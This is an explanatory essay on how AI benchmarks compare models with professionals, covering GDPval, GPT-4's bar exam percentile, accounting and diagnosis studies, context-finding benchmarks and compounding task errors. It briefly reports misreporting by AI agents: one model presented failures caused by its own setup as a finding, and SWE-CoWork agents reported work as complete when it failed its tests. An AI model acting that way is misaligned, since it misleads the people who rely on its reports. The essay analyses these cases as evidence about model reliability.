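Blind comparison by experts is still the best of the three methods for judging work with no single right answer. A grader who has written sales quotes for years can notice that one lacks a delivery date even if delivery dates aren't in the rubric. When a model wins or ties 85% of comparisons across 220 tasks, neither chance nor one eccentric grader can explain the result. The true quality may be higher if graders sometimes recognised the AI's work and marked it down. GDPval is therefore strong evidence that experienced professionals consider the best models' files at least as good as the human files they were compared with.

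Averaging grades can't remove the errors that graders share. If finding a wrong figure takes an afternoon and each grader spends an hour or two, nine graders may miss it as easily as one. Graders also know the occupation but not the particular client. By contrast, the maintainers in METR's study knew their own projects, so they could spot a change that worked but would cause trouble in those projects.

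Researchers could plant errors in some deliverables and count how many the graders miss. They could also have experts rate the severity of faults in every deliverable, including the winners and the human-made ones. Without such figures, a firm that has good reason to use a high-scoring model's drafts still has little basis for deciding which ones to send out unchecked.

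## Which professionals is the AI compared with?

A win on GDPval means a grader preferred the AI's file to one particular expert's, so the significance of the win depends on how skilled that expert is. "The level of a profession" could mean the level of its best members, its typical members, its juniors, or those who barely qualify for a licence. An AI could draft leases better than most first-year lawyers and still be far worse than a partner who has specialised in property for twenty years.

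Benchmarks differ in which professionals they compare AI with. Patwardhan and colleagues wanted experts with a record of promotion and management, and accepted fewer than 10% of applicants. The Remote Labor Index uses whichever freelancer a client happened to hire. In the MIT study, raters compared each response with what they thought an average worker would produce. Some suites name a rank without testing anyone who holds it. Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* lists "investment banking associate" and "big law associate" among the jobs in its APEX-1 suite, but a model's score shows how much of a rubric it met, and a real associate might have met more or less.

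A model's win rate would equal its percentile within the occupation if test makers drew a professional at random for each task, the quality of each professional's work did not vary between tasks, and graders never erred. A model that won 80% of comparisons would then be better than 80% of the occupation. GDPval's experts, however, are a selected group, so a model that equals them is probably above the occupation's median.

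### Good enough for a licence

Licensing bodies need to know whether a candidate is good enough, however many others are better. Many set their pass marks by the Angoff method, named after the psychologist William Angoff. A panel of experts first agrees on what a borderline candidate is like. Assessment Strategies Inc.'s *The Angoff Method of Standard Setting* (2014) describes this as a person with the minimum knowledge and skills needed to practise. Each judge then estimates, for every question, the share of such candidates who would answer correctly. If *p*ᵢⱼ is judge *j*'s estimate for question *i*, and there are *J* judges, the pass mark is

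(1/*J*) × Σⱼ Σᵢ *p*ᵢⱼ.

Suppose a test has four questions, and one judge expects 90% of borderline candidates to get the first right, 70% the second, 60% the third and 40% the fourth. That judge therefore expects borderline candidates to average 2.6 correct answers. If two other judges arrive at 2.2 and 2.7, the pass mark is the average of the three totals, 2.5 out of 4. Examiners can be more confident in the pass mark when the judges' totals are close together.

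The method works for almost any kind of question or task, according to The Bar Examiner, a magazine for US bar examiners. Ricker points out that it can also set marks for other ranks, so a panel could estimate what a junior or mid-level accountant would score. NASBA (2024), the association of state accountancy boards, reports that expert panels also recommended the pass marks for the version of the US accountancy exam introduced in 2024.

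A model's work can be good enough to use even if an expert's is better. On GDPval, experts judged that most of the GPT-5 files that lost to a human expert's were still usable. A model could also beat a careless expert with a file that no client should accept.

*MBABench-2.0* (2026), a suite of financial spreadsheet tasks, has something closer to a pass mark. A spreadsheet passes if its results are correct and it breaks only a limited number of the conventions that financial modellers learn. The paper deliberately gives no human pass rate. It argues that the standard should come from what the work requires, and that a human rate would depend on the modellers' experience, how long they had and whether anyone reviewed their work, with no obviously correct choice for any of these.

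This is a good reason not to treat any single human score as the level of a profession. But Angoff judges base the pass mark on an estimate of what real candidates can do. Without such an estimate, a model's pass rate of 30% could mean that it is far below working professionals or that most of them would fail too.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score "around the top 10% of test takers". News reports and legal scholars repeated the figure. The organisation that writes the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use, doesn't publish percentiles, and OpenAI didn't explain how it had calculated GPT-4's.

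Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, traced the likely source of the claim that GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile to charts from the February sitting of the Illinois bar exam. In the February 2019 chart, a score of 300 out of 400 was at the 90th percentile, and GPT-4 had scored about 298. But most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July. In February 2021, for example, 426 of the 710 Illinois candidates were repeating it. In the sittings Martínez compared, the median score was about 264 in February and 282 in July.

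Martínez estimated GPT-4's percentile against three other groups.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who sat the exam in July | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| People sitting it for the first time | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th to 48th | 69th | 15th |

Every row uses the same exam paper and the same GPT-4 answers. The estimates for first-time candidates assume normally distributed scores, and Martínez gives two slightly different figures for those who passed. According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the researchers who first tested GPT-4 rejected the conclusion that its percentile had been overstated. Martínez replicated the multiple-choice score but questioned how those researchers had graded the essays, so the essay percentiles could be wrong for a separate reason.

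GPT-4 still passed, with a score high enough for every jurisdiction that uses the exam (Tech Brew, 2024). A candidate who passes by a single point is fully qualified, even though almost everyone else who passed did better. But Martínez told a continuing education course that a claim about how GPT-4 compares with lawyers should be based on the people who passed, according to Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*. Among those people, GPT-4 was about average overall and near the bottom on essays, which are closer to legal work than multiple-choice questions are.

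### Twelve accountants at the end of the month

For Mercor's accounting study, Barton hired 12 certified public accountants (CPAs) and tested them on simplified versions of four tasks from Mercor's APEX-Accounting suite. Each task was a month-end close, in which a company brings its accounts up to date. The accountants had to find the right numbers in the company's working files, do the calculations and deliver a table of results.

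| | Accountants without AI | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | About 37% | 100% |
| Range | 0% to about 90% | 100% on all 20 attempts |
| Time per attempt | Mostly 30 to 180 minutes | Under 10 minutes |
| Cost per rubric criterion met | $10.35 | $0.21 |

The accountants' cost is based on the median US wage for their occupation. The 49-fold difference partly reflects their lower scores, because an hour's pay buys fewer correct answers. If they had met every criterion in the same time, each criterion would have cost roughly $3.80, still about 18 times Claude's cost. Neither figure includes the cost of checking the work.

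Licensed accountants don't get 63% of their ordinary work wrong, so the tasks or the conditions must have been unusual. Barton explains that experts originally designed the tasks to make AI models fail, adding realistic but hard-to-spot requirements until they did. These requirements built on one another, so overlooking one number could lose most of the points. For example, if a figure depends on ten steps, an accountant who gets each step right 90% of the time will get the final figure right only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

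At work, a colleague or reviewer would catch some of those slips. The participants had no colleagues to ask, and they had never worked for the company. An accountant who closed the same company's books last month knows which supplier always bills late. The AI had no such history either, but without it, people lose an advantage they normally have.

The task writers had expected low scores, averaging 30% for a junior accountant and 55% for a mid-level one. These predictions resemble an Angoff panel's. The participants scored between the two figures, closer to the junior one. They weren't beginners, but "junior" may describe their performance on these tasks.

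A quality check on the full suite suggests that the conditions matter a lot. In *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), independent experts solved 20 tasks from scratch, with only the prompts and files. Their answers differed from the official ones on 3 of 276 criteria, a score of about 99%. The best model at the time, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria on the whole set of 160 tasks.

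People did far better than AI on the full tasks in July 2026, but AI did far better than people in October on simplified versions of four of those tasks. The check was meant to find faulty tasks, not to measure accountants, so the experts may have had much more time. Models have also improved. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* now reports a top score of 71.5% on a set of 100 tasks.

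Task selection also affects the comparison on the full suite. Benchek and colleagues began with 599 candidate tasks, on which leading models scored consistently high, and kept the sets on which three of those models did worst. This makes people look better by comparison. The accounting study started from the same pool, but its simplified tasks were easy enough for the newest models and still hard for people working alone under the time limit of a paid session.

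Barton's study shows that on one kind of well-defined accounting work, the best models are faster and more accurate than licensed accountants who work alone in unfamiliar files. No accountant in the study matched Claude, and chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The study is much weaker evidence about other accounting work because it used only four tasks. Even on those four, a model with 20 perfect attempts could still have a failure rate of up to about 14%.

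The study is also good evidence of rapid progress. GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored near zero on the tasks. OpenAI's o3 passed the accountants' average in spring 2025, and GPT-5 reached about 69% that summer. Some cheaper models, such as Qwen3.5-122B, still score below the accountants, so "AI" in the headline refers to the leading models.

Mercor had planned to measure how much AI helps accountants, but a person can't improve on a model that scores 100% alone. The study therefore can't show whether accountants who use AI do better than AI alone on harder or messier work.

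Licensing exams would have ranked the same test takers very differently. GPT-4 averaged 85.1% across four accounting certification exams in 2023, according to research that Benchek and colleagues cite. Barton's participants, all licensed, averaged 37% on tasks where GPT-4's successor scored close to zero. This fits the earlier argument that passing an exam is weaker evidence of a model's other abilities than of a person's.

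### Doctors without their usual help

Microsoft compared AI with doctors who lacked their normal resources. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a diagnostic exercise. A doctor or an AI starts with a few sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to a diagnosis. A separate AI model with the full case file supplies the answers, and the researchers add up the cost of the tests.

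Microsoft recruited 21 doctors in the US and UK with a median of 12 years' experience. They tried 56 recent cases and diagnosed 19.9% correctly on average, at $2,963 per case. The best doctor diagnosed 41% correctly. On the full set of cases, Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, diagnosed 79.9% correctly at about $2,400 per case, and a more expensive version diagnosed 85.5% correctly. The paper's abstract describes 80% as "four times higher" than the doctors' average.

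Nori and colleagues reasonably barred the doctors from using search engines, language models or any other online medical source, because the cases and their answers are online. But doctors at work can look up guidelines or ask a colleague. The 21 doctors in the study were also all generalists, with 17 working in primary care and four in hospitals. A family doctor who suspects a rare cancer would normally refer the patient to a specialist, which the exercise didn't allow.

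MAI-DxO, by contrast, uses one model to simulate a team of five doctors with different roles, including one who challenges the leading diagnosis and another who objects to wasteful tests. The 85.5% version runs several such panels and combines their conclusions. The teamwork explains little of the gap in accuracy, since OpenAI's o3 scored 78.6% with a simple prompt. The teamwork mainly reduced the cost, which was $7,850 per case with o3 alone.

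Nori and colleagues ask whether the right comparison is one physician or a hospital's whole team of generalists and specialists. A generalist is a reasonable baseline for a remote clinic with one doctor and no specialist within reach, though that doctor would probably have a search engine. The team is a better baseline for a patient at a large hospital. Nobody has measured how much of the 60-point gap would remain if the doctors could use references and refer patients. The cases also include no healthy patients, so the study can't show how often the system would diagnose a healthy person with a disease.

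By contrast, *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI can build AI agents for a simulated business client, compares the AI with people working under similar conditions. Two people attempted each task, with a flexible four-hour limit and access to Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8. The AI working alone, also based on Opus 4.8, did worse than the better of the two people on most tasks. On three tasks, it did no better than either.

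Two people per task is a very small sample, but a comparison with people who use AI is useful to employers whose staff already have it. These employers need to know what they would lose by removing the person. A comparison with unaided people instead shows how much of the work a person could stop doing.

### What GDPval reports about its experts

Benchmark makers often leave out details that readers need to interpret a human score. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited the reports behind 101 benchmarks that test models on questions about images. Only 49 reports gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit.

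*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting such details. It covers tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, but its requirements for human baselines make sense for any profession. Developers should report how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited. They should also report how well the people did, what resources they could use, and any differences between their test and the AI's. Developers who have no human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison, such as expert judgments.

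GDPval covers experts' qualifications and recruitment well but human performance less well, because it compares the AI's work with the expert's deliverable without scoring that deliverable separately. Each task has only one human deliverable, so readers can't tell how much another qualified person's would have differed. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their savings estimates don't account for the possibility that the human deliverable is poor.

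The conditions also favoured the humans. The experts wrote the requests they answered and could revise their work after a review, whereas the model had one attempt at a request it had never seen. A reviewer confirmed that another member of the occupation could do the task with the files supplied, but that judgment is weaker evidence than having another member attempt it. GDPval's human baseline is therefore unusually strong in some respects, unlike the unusually weak baselines in the accounting and diagnosis studies.

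The experts reported their own times, which other professionals then checked. The public tasks took an average of 404 minutes (6.7 hours) in OpenAI's cost analysis, but the paper's summary of the same tasks gives 9.5 hours. Claims about AI's speed depend on these times. GPT-5 produced its files about 90 times faster than the experts said they had. But when Patwardhan and colleagues included 109 minutes for a person to review each file, and the time to redo the task in full whenever the human's version was better, working with GPT-5 was only 1.12 times as fast as working without it. If the experts had overstated their times by about 40%, that advantage would disappear.

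For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR timed skilled professionals on more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. The professionals had about five years' experience on average. On the longer tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded, so the human level under METR's conditions was about 51%, rather than the 100% implied by assuming that professionals always succeed.

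OpenAI could find the equivalent figure for GDPval by giving each request to a second expert who had never seen it, timing the work, and including the result in the blind comparisons as though it came from a model. If the second experts won or tied 60% of the time, a model at 85% would be well ahead of them. If they also reached 85%, the model would only have matched a typical expert, and the original deliverables would be weaker than OpenAI assumed.

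## How do models fare when they must find the context themselves?

GDPval's tasks are self-contained, with a prompt and attached files that supply what a competent worker needs, apart from some public facts on the web. Even a second expert who had never seen the request would start with a good deal of help, because someone has already decided what needs doing and gathered the files.

At a real company, an account manager preparing GDPval's medical equipment quote might have a lot to do before opening the price list. A quote may be the wrong response if nobody has found out what equipment the client already owns. The shared drive may hold three price lists, and only the sales director knows which is current. If the enquiry doesn't mention voltage, the manager has to ask. The client may have requested monitors and forgotten the sensors that go with them. And the company may require a signature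 for any discount above 5%, a rule nobody has written down because everyone there knows it.

A rule like that is local knowledge, which holds in one workplace but may be wrong in another. Other knowledge is tacit, meaning people use it but can't easily put it into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in the 1960s that people know more than they can tell. An experienced account manager, for example, may sense that a client's polite reply means no without being able to explain how.

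Two classic studies of people at work show how much depends on such knowledge. In the 1980s the anthropologist Lucy Suchman filmed pairs of people using a photocopier with a built-in help system. Its designers had given the system a plan for each copying job, and it chose the next instruction by matching the users' actions to that plan. But it could detect only a few actions, such as pressing a button. When confused users happened to press the expected button, the system carried on, although anyone in the room could have seen that they were lost. Suchman argued in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987) that people use a plan as one resource for working out what to do, and that a plan can't settle every step in advance.

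Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive scientist, studied navigation teams on US Navy ships for *Cognition in the Wild* (1995). During one harbour approach, the gyrocompass failed and the crew had to correct every bearing by hand. They passed parts of the calculation back and forth until they reached an efficient division of labour that nobody had designed. Much of the skill needed to locate the ship lay in the team, its charts and its routines, so testing a single navigator would have missed it.

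The expert who writes a complete prompt for a test has therefore done part of the job already.

### Shorter prompts on GDPval

Patwardhan and colleagues tested GPT-5 on GDPval requests that they had rewritten to leave out details such as where to find particular data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. The new prompts averaged 42% of the original length in tokens, the word fragments that models process. Using grades from human experts, they found that GPT-5 did worse than with the full prompts and struggled in particular to work out the missing context. They ran the experiment on an earlier version of the public set, so its win rates aren't comparable with GPT-5's headline 39%.

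This was a fairly mild test, because the files were still in the folder and at least half of GDPval's tasks have only one reference file or none. Performance that drops under these conditions could drop much further in an office with thousands of files.

However, some of the drop may have little to do with the model's ability. GPT-5 couldn't ask questions, as any employee could. It may also have lost points for choosing a format the grader disliked, since the shorter prompt no longer specified one. The human experts had written the original requests, so they knew what the shorter prompts left out. Models have also improved a great deal since GPT-5.

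Experts rated 89% of GDPval's prompts as well specified, meaning about as clear and detailed as they would expect at work, and 8% as underspecified. This is a reasonable defence of the full prompts, since many professionals get clear written requests from colleagues. But GDPval's requests come from experienced professionals, whereas clients and patients who describe their symptoms to a chatbot often don't know which facts matter.

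### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI restored the context by giving models work that its own employees do. *How close is AI to taking my job* describes how researcher Anson Ho began in February 2026 by trying to get the best AI agents to do Ho's own job. The agents failed every task, though Ho predicted that this would change by the end of the decade.

In October, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, each model received its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

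*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average score of 65%. Scores are the share of rubric items met, and the rubrics set the standard Epoch expects of its staff. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. Hong and colleagues caution that 65% doesn't mean AI is about two-thirds of the way there, because models may have met the easier items and missed the hard ones. Epoch would have rejected the same work from an employee or asked for revisions.

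Models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgment. In one task, Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one.

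More documents might not have prevented either mistake. Astra had chosen the budget itself, so it already had enough information to suspect its own setup. Fable had the examples but had to infer from them how much a reader can take in at a glance, which is hard to state as a rule.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models, and none met the employee standard. The two newest had the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index, so leading on general benchmarks still wasn't enough for this work.

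But Epoch had already removed a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 could make an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Including the task would have raised the leaders' average slightly. If the 11 tasks averaged 65% and a twelfth scored 100%, the average would be about 68%. The test covers only a few tasks from a single employer, which limits what the score can show about other offices. Epoch was also strict in giving the models only one try, since managers often send back a new employee's first draft with comments.

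### Tax records that conflict

Surge AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers, designed its *DAYJOB* (2026) benchmark for tax work around clients who don't know what to ask. The benchmark has 50 assignments, each with its own workspace of records. The workspaces contain 1,789 files in total, with a median of 30 and a maximum of 123 per workspace. The files include tax returns, official notices, contracts, emails and a photograph of a handwritten receipt. Tax experts wrote the assignments and the grading criteria, and other experts checked that each assignment was solvable. An agent passes if its work meets at least 95% of the criteria.

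In one assignment, a client, Anna, moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wants to know whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. US homeowners can usually exclude up to $250,000 of profit from tax if they have lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. OpenAI's Astra correctly concluded that Anna would meet this condition on either date. But in all five of its attempts, it failed to mention that she would stop meeting the condition around the end of August 2027, so she could lose the exclusion if the sale were delayed for long. Claude Opus 5.5 pointed out this deadline in all five of its attempts.

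Anna's question and the public tax rules contained everything needed to spot the deadline. The hard part was noticing that something she hadn't asked about might matter more than her actual question. Opus 5.5 did this reliably here, so current models can do it in at least some cases.

The same model did worse with a separating couple who wanted to know how to divide their retirement accounts. Without checking, it told them that they weren't legally married and advised them to keep the accounts separate. In another assignment, the owner of a company that services industrial silos assumes that it operates only in Alabama, but its crews' job log lists work in five states, so it may owe tax in several of them. An agent that takes the owner's word would miss any tax owed outside Alabama.

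Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest pass rate, 10.8%, followed by Fable 5.1 at 9.6% and Opus 5.5 at 9.2%. If each model made five attempts at all 50 assignments, as in Anna's case, these rates equal 27, 24 and 23 passes out of 250, which are too close to show which model is best. An agent can also fail because of minor omissions. On a rubric of 30 equally weighted criteria, missing two is enough to fail, even if an adviser could fix both in five minutes.

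The low pass rates don't show how much of the difficulty comes from missing or conflicting information, because some assignments involve international tax or corporate transactions, which would be hard even with perfect records. Surge AI could test this by rewriting each assignment with the relevant facts laid out and comparing the scores. The same uncertainty affects AA-Briefcase, a suite from Artificial Analysis that spreads the evidence for long projects over thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, Claude Fable 5 had the best results but met every criterion on only 3% of tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met even half the criteria.

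### A simulated day at the office

*ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) simulates a nine-hour workday at each of 56 companies, so models can get answers to questions and receive new demands during the day, which isn't possible with files alone. Each company has nine business systems, 15 simulated colleagues and a handbook, which contains 29 documents according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026).

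The agent has routine duties and a project that involves several departments. It needs colleagues to complete some parts of the project, so it has to ask them in time and keep its other work going while it waits. It must also infer some of its obligations and change its priorities as new events occur. Software checks the business results, the timing and any prohibited actions. The agent passes the day only if it meets every required responsibility and does nothing prohibited.

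Claude Fable 5.2 passed 39 of the 56 days (69.6%), and Gemini 4 Carbon passed 31 (55.4%). Thirteen of the 18 models passed fewer than 20%. With only 56 days, the 95% interval for Fable 5.2 is about 57% to 80%, so its lead over Gemini could partly be luck, but its lead over the thirteen weakest models is too large to be explained by chance.

This is the best evidence so far that a leading model can find much of its own context. No one turned Fable 5.2's day into a list of complete prompts, yet it got everything right on more than half of the days. Wong nevertheless thinks current agents fall well short of the reliability that unsupervised work requires. A company would need to know what went wrong on the 17 failed days, since a late report and a prohibited payment would each count as a failure.

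Simulated colleagues may also be easier to work with than real ones. *CoworkerBench* (2026), which introduces another simulated workplace, notes that ORGWorld's colleagues follow scripts written by its makers. A scripted colleague can withhold information or reply late, but only in ways they thought to include. Real colleagues misremember, take offence, or give a different answer when their manager is in the room. One CoworkerBench task tests a different social skill, knowing when to hold back. The agent plays a financial analyst who must give the chief financial officer a board presentation by four o'clock. At 9:45 it is pressed for an early answer, and it fails one of the checks if it replies "Most likely yes".

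The simulated companies in these tests may be too tidy. *WorkWorlds* (2026) describes two earlier ones that contain only the systems and data their tasks need, without a real company's history or employees who see things differently. Even APEX-Agents, which has cluttered folders, gives every task the same pool of project files, so no employee has a partial view. An agent that treats whatever it finds as relevant could do well in a tidy simulated office but badly on a shared drive with fifteen years of staff files.

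### An engineering gap or a gap in judgment?

An optimist could argue that these results show an engineering problem, and that models already reason well enough but, like new employees, lack passwords, old emails and a memory of last month. Developers are working on this. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra can keep notes during long coding sessions and search earlier parts of them, whereas previous models relied on summaries that could omit why a fix had failed. It can also update customer records and organise a calendar. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

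The opposing view is that finding the context is a large part of professional judgment. A tax adviser is paid to realise that the crew log matters, and once someone has pointed to the log, the calculation is comparatively routine. If so, better access to company systems will give a model more files but won't help it identify the one that should change its answer.

The two views predict different results when researchers supply the missing context and change nothing else. In *SWE-CoWork*, Xuan (2026) ran a version of this experiment with 101 software assignments. Each assignment puts an agent in a simulated engineering organisation with 26 colleagues who have different responsibilities and limited knowledge. The agent starts with a brief handoff and must gather the requirements from colleagues and records, which sometimes conflict, before changing the code. The two leading models passed about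 63% of the hidden tests for new behaviour but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments.

Xuan then gave two models, GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving, the complete requirements at the start. The share of tests passed rose by about 16 percentage points, but the share of assignments completed did not change.

The 16-point rise supports the engineering view because it shows that some failures came from missing information alone. The unchanged completion rate is harder to explain on that view. If an assignment had six requirements and a model had an independent 63% chance of meeting each one, it would complete about 6% of assignments (0.63⁶). Raising the chance to 79% should quadruple the completion rate to about 24%. Since the rate didn't move, almost every assignment must still contain something the model gets wrong even after being told exactly what to build.

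The records of the agents' work suggest why. Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the colleague responsible for the matter, which would be good for a new employee, but it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. When a colleague put off answering, agents failed to follow up. They also left work unfinished after learning what it should include, and 31% of the requirements they reported as complete failed their tests. A longer memory might help agents return to forgotten questions, but it would do less to stop them from reporting work as complete without checking it properly.

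Comparisons between models support the same conclusion. All 18 models in ORGWorld worked in the same kind of workplace, with the same number of systems and colleagues, yet one passed 70% of its days and most passed fewer than 20%. Astra and Opus 5.5 had the same facts about Anna's condo. Differences in access can't explain these results, so much of the gap must lie in how models use the context they have.

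But AI can acquire this ability, and the judgment view is wrong if it implies otherwise. Ho's agents failed every task in February, and by October a model was making charts that Epoch was willing to use. Opus 5.5 found a deadline that a good adviser would have found. Most plausibly, access and memory will close part of the gap, and the rest depends on judgment that models are gaining quickly but unevenly.

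Even better models won't be able to find some local knowledge, because nobody has recorded it. An agent with a year of a company's emails might infer the rule about discounts above 5%, but it can't look up something that two partners agreed in a corridor. A company could transcribe more of its meetings, though its staff would have less privacy and speak less frankly, or it could have an employee brief the agent as they would a temporary worker.

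Firms can avoid much of the problem by having a professional write complete prompts. A model's results on self-contained tasks are then a better guide to what it will deliver. If a clear request takes twenty minutes to write and saves seven hours of drafting, the firm gains a lot. It gains much less in a case like Anna's, where an adviser who thought to put the August 2027 deadline in the prompt would already have done the most valuable part of the work.

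## Does success on separate tasks add up to doing the job?

Suppose a property lawyer writes complete prompts for every task involved in buying a shop for a client, and a model does each one well. The tasks still depend on one another. If the check of the land records misses a neighbour's right to drive lorries across the yard, the negotiation will start from the wrong price and the contract will lack a clause to deal with it, even if both are otherwise done well. Someone also has to set priorities, perhaps putting the purchase aside for an afternoon because another client faces a court deadline. An average score on separate tasks doesn't measure how errors carry over or how well priorities are set, because each task starts afresh with correct inputs.

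### Jobs as sets of tasks

Economists have analysed jobs as sets of tasks for more than twenty years, mainly to explain how computers affect work. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) distinguished routine tasks, such as a bookkeeper's calculations, which a machine can do by following explicit rules, from nonroutine tasks, such as making a persuasive argument, for which nobody could write down the rules. They argued that computers replace people in routine tasks but make nonroutine work more valuable, because most production needs both. For example, a lawyer who can search past cases quickly and thoroughly can write a better argument.

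Language models have moved the boundary because they learn from examples and can write persuasive arguments without being given explicit rules. The idea that some tasks make others more valuable doesn't depend on where the boundary lies.

Autor and colleagues also pointed out that a machine can take over a task without copying everything a worker did. Cash machines replaced many of bank tellers' functions, though they can't make conversation with customers. Employers may likewise decide they don't need everything professionals do.

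The effect on workers also depends on which tasks a machine takes. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) found that automation raised wages and reduced employment in occupations where it removed the less expert tasks, and lowered wages and raised employment where it removed the more expert ones. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) compare two kinds of clerk over about four decades. Software took over accounting clerks' filing and simple arithmetic, leaving them with the harder reconciliations. Their wages rose 39% and employment fell 32%. Inventory clerks lost the tracking and pricing calculations that had required training, and kept the counting and stocking. Their wages fell 13%, but employment grew 175%. Knowing that AI can do half of an occupation's tasks would not have been enough to predict either result.

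### When one weak task spoils the rest

Many measures of AI's potential effect on an occupation add up the tasks that AI can do or speed up. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) instead consider jobs in which the qualities of the tasks multiply together. The economist Michael Kremer introduced this kind of model in 1993 and named it after the faulty rubber seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

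Two models that both average 74% across a job's five tasks would tie on a benchmark that reports only the average, but they could differ in how well they do the whole job. Suppose one model scores 74% on every task, and the other scores 90% on four tasks and 10% on the fifth. If the quality of the job's output is the product of the task scores, the first model's output is 22% of the maximum (0.74⁵) and the second's is 7% (0.9⁴ × 0.1).

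When the qualities of separate tasks multiply, automating one task can also make the remaining human work more valuable. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an article in the economist Alex Imas's newsletter, explains how. Suppose a worker divides ten hours equally among five tasks, and a machine takes over one at the same quality. The worker can now spend two and a half hours on each of the other four instead of two. If quality rises in proportion to time, each of those four tasks improves by 25%, and output rises to 2.44 times its former level (1.25⁴). Output would rise even if the machine did its task only half as well as the worker had.

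That result depends heavily on the assumption about time, since an extra half hour rarely makes a contract 25% better. But the general point holds whenever a worker can use the saved time well. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks depend on one another, measures that add up tasks will overstate how many workers AI displaces. Even then, a more productive worker may lose their job if customers don't want the extra output.

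Jobs with many linked tasks may also change abruptly. Imas's newsletter gives the example of a firm that must spend $10 million to automate a task. If nineteen other tasks still need a person, the investment saves only part of that person's time. If it's the last task that needs a person, the firm can save the whole salary. A job could therefore look secure while AI takes over most of its tasks, then disappear soon after AI can do the rest.

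### Twenty steps at 95%

Errors can accumulate even when performance on every task is strong. If a job has twenty steps and each has an independent 95% chance of success, all twenty will succeed only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

People would have the same problem if they never checked their work. Suppose someone checks each step before starting the next, and catches and fixes a share *c* of the errors. Each step then ends up right with probability 1 − 0.05(1 − *c*).

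| Share of errors caught at each step | Chance that all twenty steps end up right |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 80% | 82% |
| 95% | 95% |

Moderately good checking more than doubles the success rate, but it requires twenty checks. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) studies when a firm would do better to check only the final output. In one example, a data scientist defines a business question, finds the data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. AI could do the three middle steps as one chain, and the data scientist would check only the report. This saves two reviews, but the chain is more likely to fail than any one of its steps.

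If a perfect checker sends back each faulty step, a twenty-step job takes about 21 steps and 21 checks on average. If the checker looks only at the finished work and has the AI start again whenever something is wrong, the job takes about 56 steps but fewer than three checks. AI steps are often cheap and human checks expensive, so the second method could cost less, provided that faults are still visible in the finished work. In the shop purchase, a checker who saw only the finished contract might not find out about the neighbour's lorries, even if the contract was perfectly drafted.

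In this model, a firm may even give AI a step that a person does better, because handing it to the person would break the chain and add another check. Consistent with this, Demirer and colleagues found that people were more likely to use AI for a step when they also used it for the steps on either side. When workflows had the same share of steps suited to AI, people used AI less in those where such steps were scattered. O\*NET doesn't record the order of an occupation's tasks, so the researchers had a language model work it out. They got consistent results from business processes that practitioners had documented in order.

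The 36% figure also depends on the steps being independent. If a model fails every step on one job in twenty and none on the others, it still averages 95% per step but completes 95% of its jobs. If it fails exactly one step in every job, it again averages 95% per step but completes none of them.

### Does trying again help?

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google researchers, measures how models' failures cluster, though on simple puzzles rather than professional work. The researchers wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They ran each question six times on 18 models.

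On a single try, the five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers out of 16. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this stricter measure. Small differences between models also became large. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try, but 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure, where it scored 63.0% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4%.

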